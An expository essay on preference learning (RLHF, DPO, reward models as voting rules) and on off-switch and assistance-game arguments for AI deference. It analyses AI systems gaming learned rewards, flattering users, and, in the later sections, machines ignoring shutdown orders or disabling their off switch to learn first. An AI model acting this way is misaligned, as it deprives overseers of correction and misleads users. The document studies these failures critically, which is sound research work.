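In the last step, reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more likely. Developers usually also penalise the policy for moving too far from a reference policy, the model as it was before this stage of training. The training objective is

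$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\,r(x,y)\,\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

where D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy π has moved from the reference policy, and β is the strength of the penalty. The policy that best meets this objective is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

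Suppose the reference policy gives the candid and the flattering reply equally often, and the candid reply scores ln 3 higher. If β is 1, the best policy gives the candid reply three times as often as the flattering one, or 75% of the time. If β is 0.5, the ratio is 3², and it gives the candid reply 90% of the time. If β is 0.1, the ratio is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1. The labels are the same in all three cases. How often the trained chatbot gives a reply therefore depends on the developer's choice of β as well as on how often annotators picked that reply.

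Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which researchers introduced in 2023, produces a policy from the same labels without training a separate reward model. It uses the formula for the best policy in reverse. If a policy is optimal for some reward function, that function must be

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

where c(x) is the same for every reply to the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between scores, so c(x) cancels. Developers can then put the policy's own probabilities into the loss and adjust the policy directly:

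$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(\text{chosen} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{chosen} \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(\text{rejected} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{rejected} \mid x)}\right)$$

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), as before. In our example, the same policies minimize the loss, giving the candid reply 75% of the time when β is 1 and 90% of the time when β is 0.5.

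DPO therefore removes the separate reward model but still assumes that differences between scores explain people's choices. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) distinguishes the error that arises when choices don't have this structure from errors caused by a small network or too little data. It is also misleading to say that a model trained with DPO has learned to "prefer" the chosen replies. The loss depends only on the margin between the two replies, and Lambert notes that training can make both less likely, as long as the rejected one becomes less likely by more. The model may then produce a reply that no annotator compared.

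### When annotators judge what comes next

The comparisons discussed so far are between complete replies. In other RLHF work, people compare short clips of a longer activity, such as a few seconds of a video game. The usual method assumes that the probability of picking a clip depends on the sum of the rewards within it. But people can also see what is likely to happen after a clip ends.

In the corridor of three squares, every move has a reward of −1 and the task ends at the right-hand square. In one clip the agent moves from the left square to the middle, and in another it moves from the middle back to the left. Both clips have a total reward of −1, so the usual method predicts that people will pick each one half the time. Most people would surely pick the first, because the second shows a mistake.

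W. Bradley Knox and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge clips by regret, the return the agent lost by not acting optimally. The move to the middle has a regret of 0. The move back has a regret of 2, because it uses up a move and leaves the agent one move further from the end. With regret in place of summed reward, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that about 88% of people will pick the first clip. Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted people's choices better than summed reward did.

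A developer who assumes the wrong model of how people choose will misread the labels. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may make this choice because she enjoys vegetables more, or because she dislikes them but eats them for her health. To help her, an assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

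They suppose that people judge a clip by the rewards in it plus the value of the state in which it ends:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t) + V(s_T)$$

Here V is the future reward that the person expects from that state if the agent acts well. If two clips start in the same state, comparing them this way generally amounts to comparing their regret. Marklund and colleagues proved that if people compare single steps this way and a developer fits a reward function on the usual assumption, with enough varied data the fitted "reward" for each state is its value, apart from a constant. With longer clips, the fitted function is a mixture of reward and value. In both cases, the learned function assigns reward to states for leading to something good, as well as for being good.

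Their main example has three states. In the first, the agent waits for a chance to move on and gets a reward of 0. The second has a reward of −1, and the agent can stay there or continue. The third is the goal, which has a large reward and sends the agent back to the first. Suppose the reward at the goal is 20, and each attempt to leave the first state has a one in 15 chance of success. A full circuit then takes 17 steps on average and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 1.1 per step.

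Suppose the learned reward for the stepping stone is 2 instead of −1, because people rightly saw it as progress. Under this learned reward, a circuit earns 22 in 17 steps, or about 1.3 per step, but staying on the stepping stone earns 2 per step. An agent that maximises the learned reward will therefore stay there forever. Its true reward is −1 at every step, the worst possible average. Marklund and colleagues proved that mixing even a small amount of value into the learned reward has this effect if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit. Here, a mix of 87% true reward and 13% value would be enough.

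Something similar happened in a 2018 experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the agent has to use a ladder to reach a key. The learned reward was high when the agent moved up the ladder, and the agent stayed at the top rung indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment often begins by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for about a minute, and a reward model trained on good therapists' transcripts would probably score this highly. A system that maximised the score might keep producing one-minute successes and never cure anybody, because a cured patient offers no more chances to score.

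The proof that a slight mixture is enough covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a more general theorem to future work. The harm also requires the agent to be able to collect the same misplaced reward repeatedly. A chatbot can't do this if its developers treat each reply as one complete action in training, as many do. Those developers should want replies to be scored by their expected consequences, provided that annotators judge those consequences correctly. The problem is more serious for systems trained over long conversations or tasks, because the agent has time to return to the stepping stone.

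## The argument from comparison data to human values

Developers often describe a chatbot trained on comparison labels as aligned with human preferences, or with human values. Spelled out, the reasoning is roughly this:

1. Annotators pick reply A over reply B.
2. So they prefer A to B.
3. The reward model's score measures how strongly they prefer it.
4. Satisfying people's preferences is good for them.
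5. Combining the labels of many annotators gives what people collectively want.
6. So training a model to get high scores aligns it with human values.

In the second line, "prefer" could just mean "pick". The fourth line is plausible only if the word means something closer to informed preference, and the fifth requires preferences that belong to a group. The argument is therefore invalid unless further premises connect these senses.

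### Where the steps come from

The steps of this argument come from different texts. Paul Christiano and colleagues' *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) is a standard source for the step from comparisons to a reward function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list it and the 2022 InstructGPT paper among works that assume a reward or utility function models human preferences well. But Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play video games and control simulated robots, so their method did not depend on whether satisfying a preference makes anyone's life go better.

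The InstructGPT researchers explicitly rejected the last step. They wrote that their procedure aligns the model with the stated preferences of particular people, mostly their labellers and themselves, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'" (quoted in Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026, *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*).

Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) makes the satisfaction of human preferences a machine's only objective. Russell uses "preferences" to cover everything a person might care about, far into the future, so a click is at most a small piece of evidence about them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues credit Russell with acknowledging that people's preferences conflict, change, are sometimes antisocial, and are hard to infer from behaviour.

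The equivocation arises only when someone combines these three texts, taking "preference" from the first two, where it means a label, and drawing a conclusion about preference in Russell's sense. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, describes this as the common assumption that a machine aligned with preferences is also aligned with values.

Smart and colleagues tried to measure how common it is for papers to use preferences as a stand-in for values. They started from four highly cited papers, including Christiano's and the InstructGPT paper, and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They kept the 94 that treated values as a central concern, and two members of the team assessed each one. By their count, 82% used preferences this way, 9% based values on principles instead, and 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by "values".

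These figures need some caution because the sample was bound to favour learning from human feedback or preferences, the subject of all four starting papers. The assessors also disagreed fairly often. They gave the same answer about preferences and principles 86% of the time, but only 75% of the time about whether a paper defined values. That 75% agreement gives a Cohen's kappa of just 0.22, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review is decent evidence that the substitution is common in this part of the literature, but it can't show how many papers draw a false conclusion from it.

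### From a click to a preference

As we saw, an annotator who applies a company's rubric may pick a reply that she wouldn't have wanted to receive. The obvious repair is to ask for her own opinion, as the Community Alignment project did. Even then, we have to assume that she tends to pick what she prefers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that makes this assumption hard to avoid. The standard model of noisy choice says that the probability of choosing an option c is

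$$P(c) \propto e^{\,k\,U(c)}$$

where U(c) is its utility to her and k measures how reliably she picks what has more utility. If we replace U with −U and k with −k, the product doesn't change, and neither do the predictions. The same clicks therefore fit a person who usually picks what she prefers and a person who usually picks what she likes less. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that favouring simpler explanations doesn't settle the matter either. Nobody believes the perverse story, but we reject it because of what we already know about people. We also know that they get tired, skim long replies and misread instructions.

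Asking annotators for a preference may help to create it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often form their preferences when asked. In one experiment, people favoured a medical treatment more when they heard its survival rate than when they heard the equivalent death rate. People also express different preferences depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or price them. An annotator who has never thought about how a chatbot should discuss a broken friendship may not have a settled view to report.

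This step holds only if the annotator is answering for herself, understands both replies, and would give much the same answer if asked in another reasonable way.

The next step, from preferring a reply to preferring it by a certain amount, is weaker, and it fails for ordinary comparison data. The gap between two scores depends on how often annotators disagree or make mistakes, so a spelling error can produce a larger gap than advice to take a dangerous dose. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes a case in which one person compares the same replies many times and her inconsistencies follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Her choices would then reveal her utilities up to an added constant, but real datasets mostly contain single answers from many people. Even in the ideal case, "utility" would be whatever makes her choose consistently, which need not be how much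 she cares.

### Flattering replies

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o is a good test of whether satisfying these preferences benefits people. Users who tried it before release seemed to like it, judging by their clicks, side-by-side comparisons and usage. OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour also looked mostly good, though none of the tests it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. After release, the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, and OpenAI later described the launch as "the wrong call".

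The company had the kinds of preference data that the argument relies on, and those data supported releasing a model whose behaviour it later considered a safety concern. The episode doesn't prove that the update left users worse off.

In two controlled experiments by Cheng and colleagues, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from an online forum, whose users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each participant read a reply that either affirmed the poster's behaviour or agreed with the forum. In one experiment, those who read the affirming reply rated themselves 62% more in the right and were 28% less willing to make amends than those who read the other reply. In the other experiment, the differences were 43% and 21%. Neither a warmer tone nor the belief that a human had written the reply significantly changed these effects.

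The effects were smaller in the third experiment, a live chat in which 800 people discussed their own conflicts with a chatbot for eight rounds. A preprint by Cheng and colleagues reports that participants in both the live chat and the first reading experiment rated the flattering replies about 9% higher in quality. An exploratory analysis suggests that the effects arose partly because the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view.

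Each participant saw only one kind of reply, so we can't tell from these ratings which reply people would click on if they saw both. In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, participants tried all three chatbots, and most chose the affirming one. When a participant refuses to apologise, the other person loses most directly. The results are therefore stronger evidence against the claim that highly rated replies serve human values, which include fairness to one's friends, than against the claim that they benefit the user. The forum provided an independent judgment of the four imagined disputes, but nobody heard the other side of the real ones.

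One response is to correct the preferences first, by ignoring choices that people make in ignorance or under a bad influence. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, argue that we can't do this using preferences alone. If someone puts her career ahead of her relationships, her choices look the same whether she is ambitious or under pressure from others. We need a standard from outside the preference data to decide which influences distort a choice, or what counts as full information.

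Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, agree that preference data may not track human flourishing, but warn that a system with its own idea of flourishing can become paternalistic. They would let users set the standard by authorising a system to hold them to their longer-term aims. The user who asks about her friend could tell the chatbot in advance that she wants to know when she is in the wrong. That request would be better evidence of her informed preference than a click made while she is still hurt.

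Another option is to show the user's question to strangers and have them label the replies. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, suggests that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and labels the replies. If so, strangers' labels could give a company better evidence about which advice is good. But a stranger's choice isn't the user's preference, so the company could no longer say that it is giving users what they prefer.

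The claim that satisfying these preferences is good for people therefore holds only under certain conditions. It is reasonable when people choose for themselves and can judge the result, for example when they have tried two explanations of how to format a spreadsheet and then compare them. For advice about personal conflicts, most of the available evidence is against the claim.

### Roles instead of preferences

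Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that the underlying problem is a set of four theses, which they call the preferentist approach:

- People's behaviour is well modelled as roughly maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, and a utility or reward function can represent those preferences.
- Rational agency consists in maximising expected utility, and we should design and analyse AI systems by this standard.
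- An AI system is aligned with one person if it acts to satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
- An AI system is aligned with many people if it does the same for their combined preferences.

The first thesis supports the step from clicks to preferences and scores. The third and fourth would make the argument's conclusion true almost by definition, because they equate alignment with satisfying preferences. The argument doesn't need the second, which is about how an AI system itself should choose.

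Against the first thesis, they argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. The user may value both honesty and kindness without having a fixed rate for trading one against the other. Her preference for one reply reflects how she weighed them on that occasion, and a single score can't show what she was weighing. They conclude that learning a reward function suits only narrow tasks where people are willing to put everything they care about on one scale. Against the third thesis, they argue that a person's preferences vary over time and between contexts, so they don't give a general-purpose assistant a stable target.

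Their alternative is to align each AI system with the standards appropriate to its social role. A chatbot that gives advice should meet the standards of a good assistant, which everyone with a stake should negotiate and agree on. On this view, the chatbot should tell the user about the broken promise if a good assistant would, whichever reply she would have clicked on.

An annotator who follows the instruction to favour helpful, truthful and harmless replies is judging whether a reply meets a standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise current methods for confusing such judgments with all-things-considered preferences. If we correctly describe the labels as judgments of this kind, we no longer need the premise that satisfying preferences is good for people, but we would need to show that the standard is good and that the annotators applied it well.

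But people disagree about standards too. Li gives the example of hospitals, where nurses may focus on holistic care and speaking up for the patient, while physicians focus on accurate diagnosis and treatment. Li also points out that asking communities to work out their own standards burdens them, and may work best for those that already have good institutions for this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour principles that people with different interests could all agree to, but they offer this as a research agenda and don't claim a decisive argument for it. Their approach changes what people have to agree about, but it still needs a way to combine people's views.

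### When a minority cares more

Suppose 100 annotators compare replies A and B. Sixty would gain one unit of well-being from A and nothing from B. The other 40 would gain ten units from B and nothing from A. We assume these units are comparable between people, although choices alone can't establish that. Reply A then produces a total gain of 60 units, and reply B produces 400.

If everyone picks the reply that is better for them, A wins 60% of the comparisons, so the reward model scores it higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the original chatbot gave both replies equally often and the penalty β for changing it is 0.1, the trained chatbot will give A about 98% of the time. The labels would have been the same if the people who picked A had been the ones with ten units at stake.

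Oddly, less reliable annotators would improve the result. Suppose that each person chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to her own gains and multiplied by a number κ that measures how sharply people respond to differences. The share of picks that go to A is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{0.6}{1 + e^{-\kappa}} + \frac{0.4}{1 + e^{10\kappa}}$$

If κ is 1, the 60 pick A only 73% of the time, because they have little at stake, while the 40 almost always pick B. A's share is 44%, so B gets the higher score. If κ is 2, the 60 pick A 88% of the time, and A wins with 53%. The ranking flips when κ is about 1.6. So the reply the chatbot learns to give depends on how consistently people choose when they don't much care, which a developer can't determine from one anonymous label per person.

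Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that the problem arises whenever the chance of picking a reply is not a linear function of how much better it is. Populations with different average gains can then produce the same labels, even when there are only two replies. The labels carry some information about strength of preference, but not enough to determine which reply is better on average.

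### A voting rule inside the reward model

When there are more than two replies, standard fitting approximates a voting rule known as the Borda count. A reply's Borda score is the probability that a random annotator picks it over a rival y′ drawn at random from the pool:

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'}\left[\,P(y \succ y')\,\right]$$

Parts of this result go back to Zermelo's work on tournaments, and Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023) restated it for RLHF. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. When the loss is as low as possible, no small change to any score can reduce it. Taking the derivative with respect to the score of a reply y shows that this requires

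$$\mathbb{E}_{y'}\left[\,\sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big)\right] = \text{Borda}(y)$$

The left side is the average win rate that the scores predict for y, and the right side is y's actual average win rate. Since the left side increases with r(y), a reply with a higher Borda score must also have a higher reward score. The proof assumes unlimited data and a separate, freely adjustable score for every reply. A real reward model satisfies neither assumption, so it matches the Borda ranking only approximately.

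To see what this means, add a third reply, C, which is a slightly clumsier paraphrase of B. Everyone prefers B to C. The 60 still like A best, and the 40 like it least. If annotators compare each pair equally often and always pick what they prefer, the win rates are as follows:

| Reply | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
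| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

With only A and B in the pool, A gets the higher score. Adding C gives B the highest score, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. B happens to be better for the group in this example, but adding C would have put B first even if the 40 had only a hundredth of a unit at stake.

Halpern and colleagues consider this a practical concern because language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so a reply's score can depend on how many near-copies of it the developer sampled. One proposed remedy gives less weight to replies that closely resemble others, but someone has to decide what counts as a close resemblance. Many developers also replace the individual labels for each pair with the majority's choice before fitting. This is a different voting rule, which ranks replies by how many majority contests they win, and it ranks A first again.

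The Borda count tends to favour replies that most people find acceptable over replies that some love and others hate, which may suit a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. But using it means choosing one voting rule over others, and developers who think they are only estimating a score make that choice without noticing.

### How much welfare can be lost

Gölz and colleagues calculated how bad the results can get. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility the method achieves. With reliable annotators, choosing A over B in our example gives a ratio of 4 to 0.6, or about 6.7.

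Their theorems put each person's utilities between 0 and 1 and assume that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula with sharpness κ. If each person contributes one comparison and there are many possible replies, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

$$D(\kappa) = \frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

If κ = 5, someone comparing a reply worth 1 to her with a reply worth 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time. D is about 2.5 in this case, so even with unlimited data, no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the possible average utility. The proof uses a population in which a small minority gains a great deal from one reply, while everyone else gains a very small amount from any of the others. With the right group sizes, people choose each reply 50% of the time in every pairing, so no method can tell from the labels which reply is the valuable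 one.

| Method | Worst case, free to change the model | Worst case, limited change |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | at least D(κ) | at least D(κ) |
| Nash learning | D(κ) | D(κ) |
| RLHF or DPO | at most D(κ)², and at least about κ when κ is large | can grow exponentially with κ |

Nash learning from human feedback doesn't use scores. It looks for a policy whose replies would win, on average, at least half of their comparisons against those of any other permitted policy. This is the best possible guarantee, but it doesn't ensure good results in every case. In our example it would always give A, with or without the paraphrase, because A beats each rival by 60 to 40.

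RLHF does much worse in the last column because the compared replies can differ from those the original chatbot usually gives. For example, nearly all the comparisons might involve a popular reply that the original chatbot almost never gives. The fitted scores then mostly reflect how other replies fare against the popular one. A trained model that has to stay close to the original must choose between two of those other replies, and their scores may rank them in the wrong order. If the pairs are chosen in certain other ways, the result can be arbitrarily bad, whatever the value of κ. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether losses this large can occur when the compared replies come from the original chatbot itself. Their results describe worst cases and don't estimate how much users of any existing chatbot lose.

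### Unanimous preferences and richer data

A reward model can even contradict a preference that everyone shares, because it has to score new replies from their features and so can't score each reply independently. In a simple case, three replies contain zero, one and two examples, and the score must be a fixed multiple of the number of examples. Everyone likes the reply with two examples best and the reply with one, which is misleading, least. Fitting the score to the labels gives a positive multiple, because the labels favor the reply with two examples over both of the others. The misleading reply therefore scores higher than the reply with no examples, although everyone prefers the reply with none.

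In that case no multiple could have reproduced the shared ranking. Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that standard fitting can contradict a unanimous preference even when each annotator's own ranking fits a score of the permitted kind. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) calculates how far scores would have to depart from such a formula to agree with every unanimous preference and, where possible, every majority. It also introduces a fitting method that penalises violations, which produced 16% fewer of them than standard fitting on a real dataset that identified individual annotators. All this work concerns scores that are linear in fixed features, but developers usually train the features too, so we don't know how often large reward models contradict unanimous preferences.

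Better data would help with some of these problems. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons from each annotator can be enough to identify the different types of people in a population, under fairly mild conditions. Asking people to pick the best of three replies, or recording how long they take to decide, can also reveal more.

Someone would still have to decide how to use the information. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, say that RLHF "largely sidesteps" this question. They show how to maximise a weighted sum of individual utilities while limiting how much any person or group can lose, and apply the method to people's preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot replies and trolley problems. In our example, a developer could choose B as long as the loss to the 60 stayed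 within the limit. But their model uses the Bradley-Terry formula to infer each person's utilities from her choices, so the size of the inferred utilities depends on how consistently she chooses. Unless the weights correct for this, a careless annotator counts for less than a careful one with the same amount at stake.

The pooling step fails if "what people collectively want" means what would benefit them most in total, or a collective will that exists independently of the voting rule. The weaker claim that the scores roughly reflect how the annotators would vote under one particular rule is defensible, but the result still depends on who the annotators are. Of the 94 papers that Smart and colleagues reviewed, 91% didn't specify which group's values they were referring to, and only 29 papers reported how many people rated the outputs.

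### Labels as evidence

A developer can accept all of this and still defend RLHF by arguing that labels only have to be useful evidence about which replies are better. They can be useful evidence without revealing anyone's deepest preferences, measuring the strength of those preferences, or adding up to a collective will. OpenAI takes roughly this view of user feedback. It considers a thumbs-down useful because one usually means that something went wrong, and it says that it is responsible for interpreting feedback correctly. After the GPT-4o episode, it committed to blocking a release based on testers' impressions even when users' ratings look good.

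This defence is strong because it replaces the doubtful bridging premises with one that developers can test. They can check labels against facts, expert opinion or later outcomes, and stop using them where they do badly. Halpern and colleagues note that these methods have worked well on tasks where evaluators largely agree.

But training on preference labels can make later labels less reliable as evidence of which reply is better. Suppose that in 80 of every 100 pairs, one reply contains a factual error, and annotators always reject it. In the other 20, both replies are accurate but one is more flattering and gives worse advice, and annotators always pick that one. The labels identify the better reply in 80% of pairs, so a developer has good reason to train on them. Once training has eliminated the errors, only pairs of the second kind remain, and the same annotators now pick the worse reply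 every time. A developer who relies on labels as evidence therefore has to keep checking them as the model changes.

The final step, from high scores to alignment with human values, doesn't hold in general, because it depends on claims about the strength of preferences and how to pool them that the labels don't support. A weaker conclusion does hold, and the InstructGPT paper claimed little more. Training on comparison labels, with continued checks, tends to improve a chatbot's replies in the respects that its annotators were asked to judge and could judge well.

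## The argument that uncertainty about human utility makes AI defer

An RLHF reward model gives each reply a single score, and training pushes that score up whether or not the score is right. Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* proposes a different design, in which nobody gives the machine a fixed objective. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) restates Russell's three principles: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. An assistance game is a mathematical model of this design in which a human and a machine share one utility function that only the human knows.

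Proponents hope that a machine uncertain about its objective would let people switch it off. A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to resist because, in Russell's phrase, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". An uncertain machine could instead treat a human reaching for the switch as evidence that it was about to do something wrong.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this idea into a theorem. A machine is considering an action, such as booking a hotel room. It can act at once, bypassing its off switch, it can switch itself off, or it can defer, which means proposing the action and waiting for the human to allow it or press the switch. Let U be the action's utility to the human, and let switching off have utility 0. The human knows U, but the machine has only a probability distribution over it.

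Suppose that the human allows the action exactly when U is positive. Deferring then yields U when U is positive and 0 otherwise, which is the larger of U and 0. This is never less than U, the result of acting, and never less than 0, the result of switching off. The same holds for the averages over the machine's beliefs:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0)$$

So deferring is at least as good as either alternative. It is better than acting if there is any chance that U is negative, and better than switching off if there is any chance that U is positive.

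For example, suppose the machine assigns a 60% probability to U being +10 and a 40% probability to U being −20. Acting yields 6 − 8 = −2 on average, and switching off yields 0. Deferring yields 6, because the human lets the good action through and stops the bad one. Deferring is still better if the machine assigns a 95% probability to U being +10, although by a smaller margin. But if the human then makes the wrong decision 20% of the time, deferring yields 0.95 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.2 × 20 = 7.4, which is less than the 8.5 from acting.

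| Machine's belief about U | Human's error rate | Act | Switch off | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% +10, 40% −20 | 0% | −2 | 0 | 6 |
| 60% +10, 40% −20 | 20% | −2 | 0 | 3.2 |
| 95% +10, 5% −20 | 0% | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 |
| 95% +10, 5% −20 | 20% | 8.5 | 0 | 7.4 |

### From pressing a switch to what is good

In words, the argument is roughly this:

1. The machine's only aim is to maximise U, which measures how well things go by the human's own preferences.
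2. It is unsure whether U is positive for the action it is considering.
3. The human will switch it off if and only if she prefers to.
4. So she will switch it off if and only if U is negative.
5. So the machine can expect the most U by letting her decide.

In the first line, "preferences" means something like the human's informed preferences, or her good. In the third line, the machine observes only whether she presses a switch. If "prefers" there means "chooses", the third line is trivially true, but the fourth doesn't follow from it.

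If we define U, the human's utility, as whatever her choices reveal, the machine will always have a reason to defer, but it will be serving her choices and not necessarily her interests. A chatbot built this way would tell a user who cut off her friend that she did nothing wrong, if that was the reply she would click on.

Unless the human's utility U is defined by her choices, the argument needs a further premise, that her choice tracks U better than the machine's own estimate does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume a rational human in their main theorem, and they attribute the incentive to defer to both the machine's uncertainty about what she wants and her being good at choosing it. The equivocation arises only when someone cites the theorem as proof that uncertainty alone makes machines defer.

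We can work out how good her choices have to be. Let G be the expected gain from the action, counting only the cases where U is positive, and L the expected loss, counting only those where it is negative. If she errs with probability ε whatever the stakes, deferring yields (1 − ε)G − εL, which beats both alternatives when

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\min(G, L)}{G + L}$$

The right-hand side is the chance that the machine's best guess is wrong, weighted by the stakes. For the unsure machine, G is 6 and L is 8, so deferring is best if the human errs less than 43% of the time. For the confident machine, G is 9.5 and L is 1, and the limit falls to 9.5%.

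People may err less when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human of this kind, and suppose that the machine's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring over the better alternative is then

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

Here π(U) is the probability that she allows an action of utility U, π′ is how steeply that probability rises with U, and C is the event that she overrules the machine's best guess. The second term is the utility that would be lost if her interventions were random. The first is larger when the machine is more uncertain and her decisions respond more to U. For a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, the first term is tiny, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues agree that the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. Designers also can't simply add uncertainty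 until the machine always defers, because a machine that is less certain than its evidence warrants will be less useful.

### Machines with the wrong model

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that infers what a human wants from the series of orders she gives it. They proved that if the robot's model of the human is correct, acting on its best estimate of what she wants yields at least as much value on average as always obeying. The best possible robot always obeys if and only if the human always gives the best order. Otherwise, its obedience declines as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are best.

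This disobedience helps the human only because the robot's model is correct. In simulations where the model left out features that the human cared about, the robot obeyed less than it should have, and sometimes did worse than a blindly obedient robot. Adding irrelevant features made it more obedient, and it still did better than a blindly obedient robot. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving robots models with too many features rather than too few, and erring towards obedience for now. They also propose a check in which the robot obeys every order for an initial period and works out how often its model would have led it to follow an order if that order had been the first one given. If it would not nearly always have obeyed, its model is probably missing something and it should go on obeying.

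Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed how a programming error can defeat both the theorem and the check. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original form of the assistance game.) In the example, a safe option is worth 1 to the human, and a risky one is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on her values. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer got a sign wrong, making the machine count the −50 as +54. To a machine with this fault, the risky option is worth either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so nothing she orders can change its decision, and it ignores an instruction to shut down. The fault and the bad outcome coincide 5% of the time, for an average loss of 2.5, which is more than she can gain in all the other cases combined.

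Milli and colleagues' check doesn't catch every such fault. If a machine can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and gives both the same label, it will seem to predict the human's orders perfectly while always taking the bad action. Carey concludes that an off switch should depend on as little as possible, ideally only on a small module with code that engineers can verify, which works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong. In the example, forcing the machine to obey shutdown orders raises the best expected result to 0.9. But the problem returns if the machine can avoid situations where the switch works, so it must also have no incentive to get around the module.

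Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that an AI can fail to defer even without a programming error. Neth adapts Russell's example of an assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel. The assistant treats every value from −10 to 90 as equally likely to be what the booking is worth to its user. Booking at once yields 40 on average, and asking first yields 40.5. If the user's answer has more than about a 1.2% chance of being misleading, because of a bad line, a white lie or self-deception, the assistant does better on average by booking without asking.

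Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared their result to a theorem that free information never makes a rational agent's decisions worse on average. Neth points out that an agent that defers gathers information but also gives up the option of ignoring the answer. If there were a 2% chance that her answer was misleading, the assistant would lose nothing by listening, but it would book the room whatever she said.

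One might reply that a machine shouldn't defer when it has good reason to think the human is mistaken. Neth accepts this if the machine's prior (its initial probabilities about what the human wants) is reasonable. But the proposal was meant to spare designers from having to specify the right objective, and specifying the right prior is presumably just as hard.

### Once the machine has learned all it can

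Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Problem of fully updated deference* considers a machine that can learn about U in other ways than by waiting for someone to press a switch. If the machine gives the action a 60% chance of being good and the human errs 20% of the time, deferring yields 3.2. If it could instead disable the switch and study her until it knew U, without losing any utility by doing so, deciding then would yield 6. The machine has a reason to avoid being shut down even before it has learned anything, because it can foresee that it will learn.

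Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted this limitation themselves. In their game, the human's decision about the switch is the machine's only source of information about U. They warn that other sources could give the machine an incentive to disable the switch and learn from them first. *The Veto Variable* (2026) likewise concludes that deference depends on both where a machine gets its information and how accurate its confidence is.

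The machine may also never become certain of the human's goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves, for a simple case with two possible goals, that if the human's action is among the best for both, seeing her do it can't make the machine certain which goal she has. But Yudkowsky argues that such leftover uncertainty doesn't preserve deference. If the machine thinks no further evidence could resolve the uncertainty, it will maximise average utility over the remaining possibilities, just as if it had a fixed utility function.

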